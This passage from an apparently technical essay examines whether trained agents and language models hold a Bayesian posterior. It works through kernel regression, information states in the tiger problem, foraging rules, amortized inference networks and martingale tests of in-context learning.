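The right-hand sides are the stored examples' similarities to the new case. The coefficients on the left are the similarities among the stored examples, with the noise variance of 1 added to each example's similarity to itself. The solution is a₁ = 1/3 and a₂ = 2/3, and the prediction is 1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · 3, again 2.33.

The methods agree about uncertainty as well. From the posterior, the variance of the new y is 2² · 1/6 + 1, or 1.67. From similarities, it is the new case's similarity to itself, 4, less what the examples account for, 1/3 · 2 + 2/3 · 4, plus the noise variance of 1, which also comes to 1.67. The second method thus reproduces the whole posterior predictive without forming a distribution over slopes. This holds for any set of examples and any new case x*, because the two calculations are rearrangements of each other. With the inputs as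 the rows of a matrix X and their answers in a vector y,

x*ᵀ (XᵀX + I)⁻¹ Xᵀ y = x*ᵀ Xᵀ (XXᵀ + I)⁻¹ y

The left side inverts a matrix with one row per unknown slope, and the right side inverts one with one row per example. Which side requires less computation depends on whether there are more slopes or more examples, so efficiency is not enough, in general, to determine which one a network has learned.

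By the working definition, an agent that uses the second method has no separable inference step. Between questions it stores only its examples, so anyone who wanted the posterior would have to compute it from them. It still answers new questions as well as an agent that uses the first method, and for x = 5 both predict 5.83. An agent can therefore answer new questions correctly without ever storing an estimate of the slope, which complicates any test that relies on changing the question.

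### What an optimal policy has to remember

The similarity method keeps the entire history, while the tiger counter keeps five states. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, give general conditions under which a summary of the history is enough for optimal choice. Write z for the summary after history h, and z′ for the summary one step later. They call z an information state if, for every history and every action,

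E[r | h, a] = E[r | z, a]

P(z′ | h, a) = P(z′ | z, a)

The first condition means that, once the summary is known, the full history doesn't help predict the next reward. The second means that it doesn't help predict the next summary either. When both hold, the recursion for Q gives the same values on summaries as on histories. The proof works backwards from the last step. If the value of the next situation depends only on z′, and the reward and the probability of each z′ depend only on z and the action, then Q also depends only on z and the action.

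The posterior meets both conditions, and it is one of nine examples that Subramanian and colleagues list. Another example is a machine whose wear can't be seen unless someone pays to inspect it. The information state is the machine's condition after the last inspection, repair or replacement, and the time since then. An agent would need to know how fast the machine wears to calculate a posterior over its present condition. Without knowing the wear rate, the agent can still keep track of the last known condition and the elapsed time, and learn by trial and error which action to take for each combination.

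In the machine example, someone who knew the wear rates could still work out the posterior from the summary. Other information states permanently lose part of the posterior. Suppose a lamp near the tiger's doors comes on at each step with a fixed but unknown probability, independently of the tiger. The posterior over everything hidden now includes the lamp's probability, and an agent would need to track it to predict its next observation. Yet the lead alone still satisfies both conditions. Subramanian and colleagues contrast their definition with an earlier, stronger one, which also requires the summary to predict the hidden state. Inferring a posterior from optimal choices needs something like that extra requirement, which optimal control doesn't impose.

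Optimal control doesn't require even the two weaker conditions, which are sufficient but apply after every action, including bad ones. The five-state counter violates the first. If an experimenter makes the agent listen at a lead of two and it hears the same side again, the counter returns to 0, the same state as at a fresh start. Opening the safer door earns an average reward of 9.4 after that extra listen and −45 at a fresh start. The counter is still optimal because an agent that follows the rule never listens at a lead of two. An optimal policy can let two histories share a memory state whenever a single plan for the rest of the episode is optimal after both, and it can ignore histories that it never produces.

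*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) ranks such memories by how much they keep. A belief is enough to predict the next observation. An information state is enough to predict rewards and its own next value. A memory at the lowest level is enough only to determine the optimal value of each action. Each level implies the next, but the reverse need not hold. Suppose that after one history every action gives a reward of 1 now and nothing later, while after another every action gives nothing now and 1 on the next step. Without discounting, the optimal values are the same, so a memory at the lowest level can merge the two histories. An information state has to separate them because the next reward is different.

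According to Ni and colleagues, a recurrent network trained only to estimate returns belongs at the lowest level, even if its estimates are perfect. If it also learns to predict its own next memory state, it reaches the level of an information state. The training objective therefore gives some indication of what to expect inside an agent, but it isn't conclusive, since a network may keep more information than its objective requires. In the tiger problem, for example, the exact values of opening each door determine the posterior, so a network that estimated them perfectly would have to keep the lead even though it wasn't trained to estimate a probability.

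However, not every small memory is enough for optimal choices. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, treat finite automata and posteriors as two cases of one scheme, in which the agent updates an internal state at each step and acts on it. A third case is a window of the most recent observations and actions, which they say generally fails the information-state conditions. In the tiger problem, after the reports left, right, right, the lead is one and the agent should listen. After right, left, right, right, the lead is two and it should open the left door. The last three reports are the same, so a window of three reports can't distinguish these histories. Inserting enough left-right pairs in both sequences creates the same problem for a window of any fixed length, whereas five states are enough for the counter. *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (2026) likewise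 gives an example in which a summary updated at each step is optimal and a window with the same memory budget is not. Optimal choices can therefore rule out some mechanisms, including a fixed-length window, provided the test includes histories longer than the window.

For agents that are only nearly optimal, Subramanian and colleagues prove a bound. If a summary predicts rewards to within ε and its own next value to within δ at each of T steps, then a policy planned from it loses at most

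2 · [ T · ε + (T − 1) · ρ · δ ]

where ρ measures how sharply the estimated values change with the summary. A good summary thus ensures a good return, but the bound doesn't work in the other direction.

### Rules of thumb in foraging animals

Biologists who study foraging also ask how much memory good choices require. Their models often treat animals as if they updated beliefs by Bayes' rule, without claiming that they do the calculation. In *Trust your gut*, Higginson, Fawcett and colleagues (2018) used simulations to test how much an animal would lose by using a simpler method.

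Higginson and colleagues simulated an animal that has to survive 2,000 time steps, roughly a winter, through alternating good and bad periods. In the baseline case a period lasts 100 steps on average, and an animal foraging at full effort finds food with probability 0.7 per step in good periods and 0.3 in bad ones. More effort finds more food but also exposes the animal to predators. The Bayesian forager updates its probability that the period is good after each success or failure, and chooses its effort from that probability and its energy reserves. A second forager chooses its effort from its reserves alone. Higginson and colleagues used dynamic programming to find the best strategy they could of each kind.

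The two foragers' chances of survival differed by 0.04% in the baseline case and by less than 1% under most of the conditions tested. Reserves build up when food is plentiful and run down when it is scarce, so their level reflects recent conditions. The Bayesian forager had a clear advantage when periods were fairly short, around 20 steps, and the difference between good and bad periods was very large, because reserves then respond too slowly.

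When periods were long and about equally common, the reserve-based forager did much better than one that made no attempt to track conditions. The small gap in survival therefore doesn't arise only because the animal's choices hardly matter, which was the explanation for the bandit policy that never explores. But reserves are not equivalent to a posterior, because they also depend on how hard the animal has foraged and how much it had stored earlier. Two animals with equal reserves may have had quite different recent luck, and a Bayesian would then assign them different probabilities of being in a good period. Reserves therefore fail even the first condition, which the tiger counter meets in its own play.

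This result comes from a model and concerns near-optimal survival, whereas the tiger counter and the two forms of ridge regression match the Bayesian answer exactly. Higginson and colleagues also cite even simpler rules in real animals. Bumblebees appear to follow a "two-strikes" rule when leaving a patch of flowers, as if they remembered only their last few attempts to find food. The larvae of one caddis fly species spend the same amount of time in each patch, whatever the conditions. Both rules can produce behavior like that of an animal that tracks how much food is available.

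Higginson and colleagues also propose an experiment to test which mechanism an animal uses. Hormones such as ghrelin and leptin help regulate feeding, and changing their levels should alter the animal's perceived reserves without altering its experience of finding food. If foraging effort changes with the hormone levels, the animal is relying at least partly on its reserves. If effort instead depends on past successes and failures, the animal has some other memory of them, although that memory need not be a posterior either.

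## Three things a network can be trained to output in place of a Bayesian calculation

Engineers can train a network to output the posterior, the posterior predictive or the action itself. The term "amortized inference" covers all three, but engineers can be sure that the agent has a posterior only if they train the network to output one.

### Paying for inference in advance

Exact inference takes a lot of computation when there are many hypotheses. Dasgupta (2019), in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, gives the example of a doctor whose patient may have any combination of N conditions. Bayes' rule requires a sum over all 2^N combinations, which is more than a million when N is 20. Approximate methods avoid the full sum, but most start over with every patient, even if the previous patient had the same symptoms.

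*Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) proposes doing much of the computation beforehand so that a program can answer many later questions quickly. Its algorithms learn to run a probabilistic model backwards, from observations to likely causes. This approach is called "amortized" inference, after the accounting practice of spreading the cost of a purchase over the years it is used.

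Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, put the emphasis on reuse. They asked 146 people to imagine a hierarchy of officers whom an enemy is trying to bribe. The general defects with probability 0.5. Every other officer defects with probability 0.7 if the superior defects and 0.3 if the superior stays loyal. Suppose two lieutenants under the same captain both defect. The probability that their captain has defected is

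0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.845

A harder question is whether the general has defected, given that we also learn a second captain has. Someone who remembers that the first captain's probability of having defected is 0.845 can answer without thinking about the lieutenants again. The general's probability is 0.7 · 0.845 + 0.3 · 0.155, or 0.64, before accounting for the second captain's defection, which raises it to 0.80.

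When people were asked the easier question first, their own answers to it helped predict their answers to the harder one, with a correlation of 0.28. The correlation was not significant when the order was reversed. In a second experiment, people also answered the harder question faster if they had already been asked the easier one. The correlation is modest, and Gershman and Goodman acknowledge that they can't tell much from their data about which algorithm people used for each question.

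The remembered 0.845 resembles the variable that the third condition for a separable inference step requires, because it can be used unchanged to answer a new question. A network trained in advance doesn't need such a variable. It may compute each answer separately and reuse only its weights, which are the same for every history.

### One bandit, three networks

In the first section's example, arm A has five wins and four losses, arm B is untried, and two pulls remain. To train a network for such situations, engineers write a simulator that draws each arm's payout rate from the uniform prior and plays out an episode. Suppose one episode has rates of 0.62 for A and 0.35 for B, and its pulls produce the same history as the example.

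A posterior network receives the history h and outputs a probability density q over the pair of rates, θ. The simulator knows the true rates, so they can serve as the label, and the loss is

−log q(θ | h)

Many pairs of rates lead to the same history. The density with the lowest average loss is the posterior, by the argument the first section gave for predictions. Here it is proportional to θ⁵(1 − θ)⁴ for A's rate and flat for B's. A separate rule then has to turn this density into a choice.

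Dasgupta trains a posterior network with a different loss, the average of KL(q ‖ posterior) over the questions the network receives. This might seem to require the exact posterior for every question, but the divergence can be rewritten as

KL(q ‖ posterior) = E[ log q(θ | h) − log p(h | θ) − log p(θ) ] + log p(h)

where the expectation is over tasks drawn from q. The last term, which is the one that is hard to compute, doesn't depend on the network. Training therefore needs only the prior and the likelihood.

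A prediction network receives the history and the name of an arm, and outputs a probability for each payout of that arm's next pull. The label is the simulated payout r, and the loss is

−log q(r | h, a)

The ideal output is the posterior predictive, which gives A a 6/11 chance of winning and B a 1/2 chance. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* introduced the name prior-data fitted networks for transformers trained this way on artificial datasets sampled from a prior. At run time, the network receives a new case, with a real dataset as context, and outputs a distribution for the missing value. TabPFN, a network of this type for tabular data, adapts to each table without changing its weights. According to Aswadi and colleagues, it is the state of the art on small real-world tables.

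An action network receives the history and outputs an arm. It plays its own episodes during training, and its loss is the negative of the total payout,

−E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ]

averaged over tasks from the prior and over the episodes that its choices produce. The ideal output after this history is B.

| | Posterior network | Prediction network | Action network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the simulator supplies | The hidden rates, 0.62 and 0.35 | The payout of one more pull, 1 or 0 | The payouts of the pulls the network chose |
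| Ideal output after this history | A density for each arm's rate | 6/11 for A, 1/2 for B | Pull B |
| Work left for a separate rule | Averaging over rates and planning | Planning | None |

The loss also determines which policy an action network learns. Suppose the engineers instead trained it to predict which arm has the higher hidden rate. Its ideal output would be the posterior probability that each arm is better, which is 6/11 for A and 5/11 for B. If it then picked an arm with those probabilities, it would be following Thompson sampling and would choose the optimal arm, B, less than half the time.

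### What a perfect predictor has to keep

As with the coin in the first section, a single prediction doesn't determine the posterior. An arm with one win and one loss has the same estimated chance of winning, 1/2, as an arm with ten of each, so a network that had to predict only the next pull could treat them alike.

Training usually requires a prediction at every step, and what the network must store between steps then depends on its architecture. If the next pull wins, the estimate should rise to 3/5 for the first arm but only to 12/23, about 0.52, for the second. An arm's present estimate and its estimate after one more win are together enough to work out its wins and losses. A recurrent network that predicts perfectly must therefore keep these counts in some form as long as it may still have to make at least two predictions about that arm, though a simple readout may not be able to recover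 the counts. A transformer has the whole history in its context and can recompute the estimate from the raw events at each step.

An agent with a good prediction network doesn't need a posterior even to explore optimally. The only probabilities in the first section's recursion for Q are posterior predictives, so a planner can add an imaginary win or loss on B to the history, run the network on each version, and work out from the predictions that B is the better choice.

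This agent has a prediction stage and a planning stage, but it may have no separable inference step. Its planner uses the full history again for each simulated pull, so the history doesn't affect the action through a single variable that encodes the posterior. Finding two stages in an agent therefore doesn't show that one of them represents a belief about the task.

### Choosing experiments with a trained policy

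Statisticians who design experiments face a problem much like the bandit problem. Before each measurement they choose a design, such as where to place a sensor, and the result gives some information about a hidden quantity θ. In the conventional Bayesian procedure, they fit the posterior after each result, then search for the design with the highest expected information gain, meaning the largest expected drop in uncertainty about θ. Both calculations have to finish before the next measurement can begin.

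Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Design*, replaced both stages with an action network. It takes the earlier designs and results and outputs the next design in one pass. Its training objective is the information that a policy π gains over the whole experiment,

I(π) = E[ log p(h | θ, π) − log p(h | π) ]

where h is the complete history and θ is the quantity that generated it. The objective is high when the history is much more probable under the true θ than under a typical draw from the prior. Foster and colleagues prove that I(π) equals the sum of the expected gains from the separate measurements, so training doesn't require the posteriors in between.

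The term p(h | π) is still intractable, since it averages over every possible θ. Foster and colleagues therefore draw L further values from the prior and score each simulated experiment by

log [ p(h | θ₀, π) / ( average of p(h | θ, π) over θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_L ) ]

where θ₀ is the true value. The expected score is never higher than I(π), and it approaches I(π) as L grows. The loss is the negative of this score.

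Bayes' rule has a small part in this training. The fraction in the score is L + 1 times the posterior probability that θ₀ would have if θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_L were the only possible values and were equally likely beforehand. Training uses this fraction only to score finished experiments. The network never receives it as an input, and nobody calculates it after training.

Foster and colleagues compared the network with step-by-step Bayesian methods on three problems. In the first, the experimenter takes 30 measurements to locate two hidden sources of a signal. In the second, a psychologist asks a person 20 questions of the form "Would you prefer £R today, or £100 in D days?" to find out how strongly that person discounts delayed rewards. In the third, an epidemiologist decides when to take four counts of infections. Ranges in the table give lower and upper bounds on the information gained.

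| Problem | Time, trained policy | Time, step-by-step | Information, trained policy | Information, step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sources | 0.047 s | 8,963 s | 10.9–12.4 | 8.8–9.1 |
| Delayed rewards | 0.09 s | 25.3 s | 5.02–5.12 | 4.45–4.54 |
| Infections | 0.005 s | 1,935 s | 2.11 | 2.08 |

The times don't include training. On the infections problem, the gap in information is about the size of its standard error, so it shows no clear difference. On the other two problems the trained policy did better, although it computed no posterior at run time.

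The step-by-step methods are not Bayes-optimal, so outperforming them doesn't mean that the network improved on Bayesian decision theory. They use approximate posteriors, which can be inaccurate, and they choose each measurement as if it were the last. Foster and colleagues illustrate the second weakness with the task of cutting a line into three equal parts. Someone who makes each cut as even as possible cuts at 1/2 and then at 1/4 or 3/4, but the best cuts are at 1/3 and 2/3. Foster and colleagues also trained the network to locate a single source on a line with only two measurements. If only one measurement were allowed, the best place for it would be 0, the center of the prior, but the network learned to measure first at about −0.4 and use the second measurement to cover the rest.

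In the search for two sources, the network first takes measurements along a spiral. After a strong signal, it takes several more close by. The designs alone can't confirm that the network is forming a hypothesis about where the source is and then checking it, though an observer could easily describe it that way. The training objective doesn't require the network to do this.

The network's architecture leaves the question open. It encodes each design and result as a vector, adds the vectors up, and computes the next design from the sum. The order of past measurements doesn't affect the optimal policy, so adding loses nothing the policy needs. It also means the history can affect the next design only through this sum, which meets the second condition for a separable inference step. In a bandit, the same architecture could encode each pull as a 1 in one of four positions (a win on A, a loss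 on A, a win on B or a loss on B), and the sum would be the four counts. Comparisons of time and information don't show whether a trained network's sum carries the posterior in readable form, because that depends on the network's internal state.

*Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) cites three more recent systems that combine the targets. Step-DAD is "semi-amortized", so it leaves some of the computation for the experiment. ALINE and JADAI, as their titles indicate, jointly amortize the choice of data and the inference from that data. Such a system produces both a posterior and an action, but it may compute them along separate paths. Showing that the posterior influences the action would require a further test, such as changing the posterior inside the system and observing whether the action changes.

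### When training favors keeping a posterior

A network trained for one fixed reward needs to keep only the information that helps it earn that reward. In the six-pull bandit from the second section, 56 sets of counts are possible before the last pull, but two memory states are enough for the final choice, one for each arm.

Suppose that just before the last pull, the experimenter multiplies B's payout by a factor c and tells the agent what c is. The agent should pull A if A's estimated chance of winning, divided by B's, is greater than c. The 56 sets of counts give 39 different values of this ratio, and for any two of them, the right choices differ at some c. An agent that must choose correctly for every c therefore needs at least 39 memory states. If the experimenter may also name any number and ask for the probability that a given arm's rate exceeds it, the agent has to distinguish all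 56 sets, and its memory then determines the whole posterior.

Limited memory strengthens the case for a shared summary. A network could store a separate answer for each value of c that occurs in training. But ten yes-or-no answers take ten bits, while six bits are enough to identify any of the 56 sets of counts. The more questions depend on the same latent task, the more memory a network saves by storing one summary for all of them. However, the summary need only cover the questions that occur in training. If those questions differ only in the value of c, the ratio is enough, and it doesn't determine the posterior.

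Limited training data may have a similar effect. *Representations of uncertainty* argues that a system without probabilities can learn any decision task, but only after long enough training, whereas a probabilistic one can apply what it knows to a new task immediately. If a network gets plenty of practice with each reward, it can learn a separate rule for each. With thousands of rewards and little practice on any of them, using one posterior for all of them is clearly more efficient, but gradient descent may not find that solution.

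The argument from memory is weaker for transformers, which keep the history in their context whether or not they summarize it. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) write in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* that training does not clearly favor transformers that infer the task separately from making the prediction. On tasks such as regression, a transformer can compare a new case directly with the examples in the context, as the similarity method in the third section does. In the paper's experiments, forcing the network to form a summary did not generally improve accuracy.

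### Errors on rare questions

All of these losses are averages over the training distribution, so rare histories have little effect on them. Suppose a prediction network is too small to tell two histories apart. The correct answer is 2/3 after one and 1/6 after the other, and the first history is 99 times as common. The single answer with the lowest average loss is

0.99 · 2/3 + 0.01 · 1/6 = 0.662

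which is wrong by 0.005 on the common history and by 0.495 on the rare one. A larger network could separate the two histories and answer both correctly.

Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *A theory of learning to infer*, use this effect to explain a puzzle about human judgment. In some studies people give too little weight to the evidence, and in others too little weight to the prior. A typical experiment has two urns, one with mostly red balls and one with mostly blue. The participants know both mixtures and the prior probability of each urn. They see a sample from one urn and judge which urn it came from. A standard way to measure the errors is to fit

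judged odds = (prior odds)^α · (likelihood ratio)^β

Bayes' rule has both exponents equal to 1, and a value below 1 means that people underreact to that source of information.

According to the theory, people have learned an approximate mapping from problems to posteriors, and its limited capacity goes mainly to the problems they meet most often. The mapping responds too little to strong evidence if the prior has usually been the better guide, and neglects the prior if the evidence has. The mapping depends on how often a question comes up, which can differ from how often the situation occurs. In Dasgupta's example, a child may ask many questions about how squirrels reproduce, though hardly anyone observes it.

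Dasgupta tested the idea on a small network with two hidden units, training it on the problems from 15 published experiments with some random problems mixed in. Like the participants, the network underreacted to the evidence, and it did so more when the sample was larger and when the urns were easier to tell apart. It also underreacted to the prior. These results only show that the model fits existing data, and Dasgupta notes that other memory-based models could learn to infer in a similar way. Dasgupta and colleagues got more direct evidence from a new experiment. By changing the mix of problems people received, they could control whether people underweighted the prior or the evidence.

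Errors that depend in this way on how common a question is suggest that a system learned its answers in advance, but they don't show which output it learned to produce. Dasgupta's network outputs a posterior, and an agent that used a separate rule to choose actions from that posterior would have a separable inference step, though an inaccurate one. An action network of the same size could make similar errors without representing a posterior at all. So if an agent chooses well on common histories and badly on rare ones, that is evidence against an exact procedure that works equally well on every history, such as counting wins and losses, but not against every kind of inference step.

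### Whether amortized inference is still inference

For a posterior network, amortized inference is still inference, and training merely moves the work to an earlier time. The network outputs the posterior, and if the rule that chooses the action uses only that output and the current rewards, the agent meets all three conditions for a separable inference step, to the extent that the output is accurate.

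A prediction network is a harder case because it can output an average over the posterior without representing the posterior. The similarity method for regression does this.

For an action network, the reply depends on what "inference" means. Gershman and Goodman discuss a well-known picture of black patches in which most people see nothing at first. Once people have made out a Dalmatian, they recognize it immediately whenever they see the picture again. Gershman and Goodman say that the visual system is reusing its earlier inference. That inference reached a conclusion about the picture, whereas an action network trained on payouts may never have drawn a conclusion about any task. Its weights reflect which actions tended to produce payouts after which histories.

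If we call the network's mapping "inference" because it agrees with Bayes' rule and decision theory on every history, then the network performs inference by definition, but that label gives us no reason to expect it to handle a new reward. The five-state tiger counter could not handle one, even though Kaelbling and colleagues derived its rule by calculating with posteriors.

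## Testing whether predictions could come from any Bayesian learner

Engineers who train a network on simulated bandits choose the prior, so they can compare the network with Bayes' rule. Nobody can write down the prior behind a language model trained on ordinary text, but an experimenter can still test whether the model's predictions could have come from a Bayesian learner with some prior. The test uses only the model's outputs and relies on two properties, exchangeability and the martingale property.

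### Exchangeable predictions and de Finetti's theorem

A model that predicts one observation at a time also gives a probability to every whole sequence, namely the product of its predictions along the way. The model is exchangeable if this probability does not depend on the order of the observations:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x_σ(1), x_σ(2), …, x_σ(n))

for every length n and every reordering σ.

A Pólya urn has this property. It starts with one ball marked heads and one marked tails. To produce a toss, someone draws a ball at random, notes its mark, and returns it together with another ball of the same mark. The probabilities of two orderings of three heads and a tail are

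heads, heads, tails, heads: 1/2 · 2/3 · 1/4 · 3/5 = 1/20

tails, heads, heads, heads: 1/2 · 1/3 · 2/4 · 3/5 = 1/20

The denominators grow by one at each toss regardless of the outcome, and reordering the tosses only reorders the numerators, so the same holds for every sequence.

De Finetti's theorem states that an infinite sequence of observations is exchangeable if and only if its probabilities have the form

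p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(x₁ | θ) · … · p(xₙ | θ) · p(θ) dθ

for some prior p(θ). The prediction after any history is then a posterior predictive. For the urn, the prior is uniform: the integral of θ³(1 − θ) from 0 to 1 is 1/4 − 1/5, or 1/20 again. After w heads and l tails, the urn gives heads a probability of (w + 1)/(w + l + 2), which is the first section's formula for a bandit arm.

The theorem applies to the sequence regardless of what produced it. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) defines θ, in effect, as the limit of the observed frequencies. If the draws from the urn continued forever, the share of heads would settle at some number, and over many runs that number would be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Given that number, the draws are statistically the same as independent tosses of a coin with that bias. But the urn contains no such coin, and nothing in it fixes the number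 in advance.

Two conditions limit the theorem's use on networks. First, the sequence must be infinite. Suppose a bag holds one red ball and one black ball, and someone draws both without replacement. Red-then-black and black-then-red each have probability 1/2, so the two draws are exchangeable. No prior over θ can reproduce them, because if two reds are impossible then θ must always be 0, yet the first ball is red half the time. A transformer has a finite context, so at best it is exchangeable up to some length. Second, as *Elicitation without Backpropagation* explains, the transformer's own distribution over sequences must be exchangeable. Exchangeable training data don't guarantee this, since the network only approximates the data.

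### The martingale property

There are too many orderings to check them all, so experimenters usually test a consequence of exchangeability. Let X₁, …, X_k be observations that the model itself generates after history h. The martingale property is

E[ p(x | h, X₁, …, X_k) ] = p(x | h)

where the average is over the model's possible continuations. After three heads and a tail, the urn holds four heads balls out of six and predicts heads with probability 4/6. One draw later its prediction is 5/7 or 4/7, and the average is

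4/6 · 5/7 + 2/6 · 4/7 = 28/42 = 4/6

Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest. The invented patients contain no new information about the drug, so adding them should not change the model's prediction for a further patient when that prediction is averaged over many sets of invented patients. If the average does change, they call it an "introspective hallucination".

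The left side of the formula is the model's current probability that the observation k + 1 steps ahead will be x. This holds for any model that generates from its own predictions, by the ordinary rules of probability. The martingale property adds that the next observation has the same probability of being x. Exchangeability guarantees this because swapping the two observations doesn't change their joint probability.

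A model can have the martingale property without being exchangeable. One example is a predictor that starts at 0.5 and moves a tenth of the way toward each new result, toward 1 after heads and toward 0 after tails. If its current prediction is p, the prediction rises by 0.1(1 − p) with probability p and falls by 0.1p with probability 1 − p, so it stays the same on average. But the predictor gives more weight to recent results, so the order of the results affects their probability. Heads-tails-heads has probability 0.5 · 0.45 · 0.495, or about 0.1114, while tails-heads-heads has probability 0.5 · 0.45 · 0.505, or about 0.1136. This predictor would pass a perfect martingale test, yet no Bayesian who thinks the tosses are independent given a fixed bias could make its predictions.

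Failing the test is also limited evidence, because it rules out only Bayesian learners for whom order is irrelevant. Suppose someone is certain that a faulty coin-tossing machine repeats its last result only 40% of the time. After a head, this person gives heads a probability of 0.40 on the next toss and 0.4 · 0.4 + 0.6 · 0.6, or 0.52, on the toss after it. These predictions are coherent but violate the martingale property. The ideal predictor in Xie and colleagues' account of in-context learning is not strictly a learner for whom order is irrelevant either, because it models text in which order matters. Falck and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that under Xie and colleagues' other assumptions it behaves much like such a learner.

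### An urn that passes and a posterior that fails

The urn passes the martingale test exactly after every history, although it contains no distribution over biases and performs no calculation. Under the working definition of a separable inference step, however, its contents are equivalent to a belief, because the balls are a running count, like the unlimited counter in the tiger problem.

The same predictions can come from a device that keeps no count. Suppose a copier has a list that starts with one head and one tail. To produce a toss, it picks an entry at random and copies it to the end of the list. After three heads and a tail, four of the six entries are heads, so its next toss is heads with probability 4/6. Its probabilities match the urn's after every other history too. The copier passes the test as the urn does, but its memory is the history itself rather than a summary like the urn's.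 To recover the posterior, someone would have to go back over the individual tosses, which the definition's first condition doesn't allow.

An agent that does store a posterior can fail. Suppose one part of the agent holds the exact posterior and calculates the probability of heads from it. A second part squares the probabilities of heads and tails and rescales them to add up to 1. After three heads and a tail, this gives

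(4/6)² / [ (4/6)² + (2/6)² ] = 0.80

The table shows what happens one toss later.

| | Exact prediction | Sharpened prediction |
|---|---|---|
| After three heads and a tail | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| If the next toss is heads | 0.714 | 0.862 |
| If the next toss is tails | 0.571 | 0.640 |
| Average, over tosses the predictor generates | 0.667 | 0.818 |

After two generated tosses the average is 0.832, so the sharpened predictions keep drifting upward and fail the test. The posterior inside the agent is still exactly right. Squaring doesn't change which of two probabilities is larger, so someone who used the sharpened predictions for even-money bets would back the same side as someone using the exact ones, every time. (At other odds the two could differ. A bet that is worth taking only if heads has a probability above 0.75 would look good to the first bettor and bad to the second.)

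Sharpening is common in practice. A language model's temperature setting controls how random its output is, and a temperature of 0.5 sharpens the probabilities by squaring and rescaling them. A martingale test should therefore sample at a temperature of 1. Further training that makes a model's answers more confident could have a similar effect without changing whatever inference comes before the output.

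The sharpened predictor also shows that a predictor can ignore the order of past data without being exchangeable. Its predictions depend only on the counts of heads and tails, but after three heads and a tail, it generates heads then tails with probability 0.8 · 0.138, or 0.110, and tails then heads with probability 0.2 · 0.64, or 0.128.

### Three experiments on language models

The best-known test of the martingale property in language models is Falck and colleagues' 2024 study, which covered Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4.

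1. Give the model n observations and tell it what kind of distribution they come from. For coin tosses, the prompt explained that they were independent and that the coin's bias was unknown.
2. Have the model generate m more observations, adding each one to the context before asking for the next. Repeat this many times, usually 200.
3. Check whether the later observations differ on average from the earlier ones.
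4. Run the same calculation on continuations from a reference Bayesian model, to find out how large a difference chance alone would produce.

The main statistic compares the two halves of each continuation:

T₁ = average over continuations of [ mean of the first m/2 values − mean of the last m/2 values ]

T₁ should be close to zero. It can also be zero for a model that fails in other ways. The faulty coin-tossing machine produces heads half the time in the long run, so T₁ detects nothing wrong. Falck and colleagues therefore use a second statistic, which compares neighboring values with values further apart:

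T₂ = average of ( x_{i+1} − x_{i+k} ) · x_i

Two neighboring tosses from the machine are both heads with probability 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.20, and two tosses with one in between are both heads with probability 0.5 · 0.52 = 0.26. So with heads counted as 1, tails as 0, and k = 2, T₂ is −0.06 instead of zero.

| Data | Observed | Generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 50 | 25 | Most models within the reference range; GPT-4 outside it for 0.3 and 0.5 |
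| The same | 50 | 100 | Departures more frequent |
| Normally distributed numbers with mean −1 | 100 | 50 | All models outside except GPT-3.5 |
| Patient records of fever and diagnosis, in words | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 outside |

GPT-3.5 passed the test on normally distributed numbers but failed a simpler check. The prompt gave the distribution's variance as 1. A Bayesian who doesn't know the mean should produce values with a variance above 1, because uncertainty about the mean adds to the spread. GPT-3.5's values had a variance of 0.711.

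A third statistic, T₃, measures uncertainty. For each continuation, Falck and colleagues estimated the coin's bias from the generated tosses alone, then calculated the spread of these estimates across continuations. For a Bayesian learner, the spread should shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observed tosses. It shrank more slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few tosses. Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian reference.

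Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The evidence is strongest for long continuations and for data that are harder to generate, such as decimal numbers that take several tokens each. On short runs of coin tosses, most of the models passed. Falck and colleagues expect long runs to go wrong for reasons that have little to do with learning. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it will make at least one error in 22% of runs of 25 tosses and in 63% of runs of 100. But random errors alone wouldn't explain why Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both drifted steadily toward 1 when they generated 1,000 tosses after seeing 100.

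Falck and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests, worsened the results, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models that had undergone it, generally did worst. They also trained the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 sequences of coin tosses with random biases. This brought it closer to having the martingale property, though it still didn't pass every check. These results don't establish how the models produced their predictions. A model that calculates a posterior and then sharpens its output would fail, while the copier would pass every check on coin tosses. Chen and colleagues apply the same test to an agent's action probabilities.

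### How much the violations matter

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) respond in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* that a failed test doesn't show how bad the predictions are. They concede that language models are not exact Bayesian predictors for exchangeable data. But predictors are usually scored by log loss, and the expected loss above the Bayesian minimum is the KL divergence described in the first section, added up over the observations. This excess loss can be very small even when a model violates exchangeability.

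Part of the loss comes from the order of the data. Write b for the Bayesian prediction, q for the model's prediction after one ordering of the data, and q̄ for its average prediction over orderings. Chlon and colleagues show that

average over orderings of KL(b ‖ q) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

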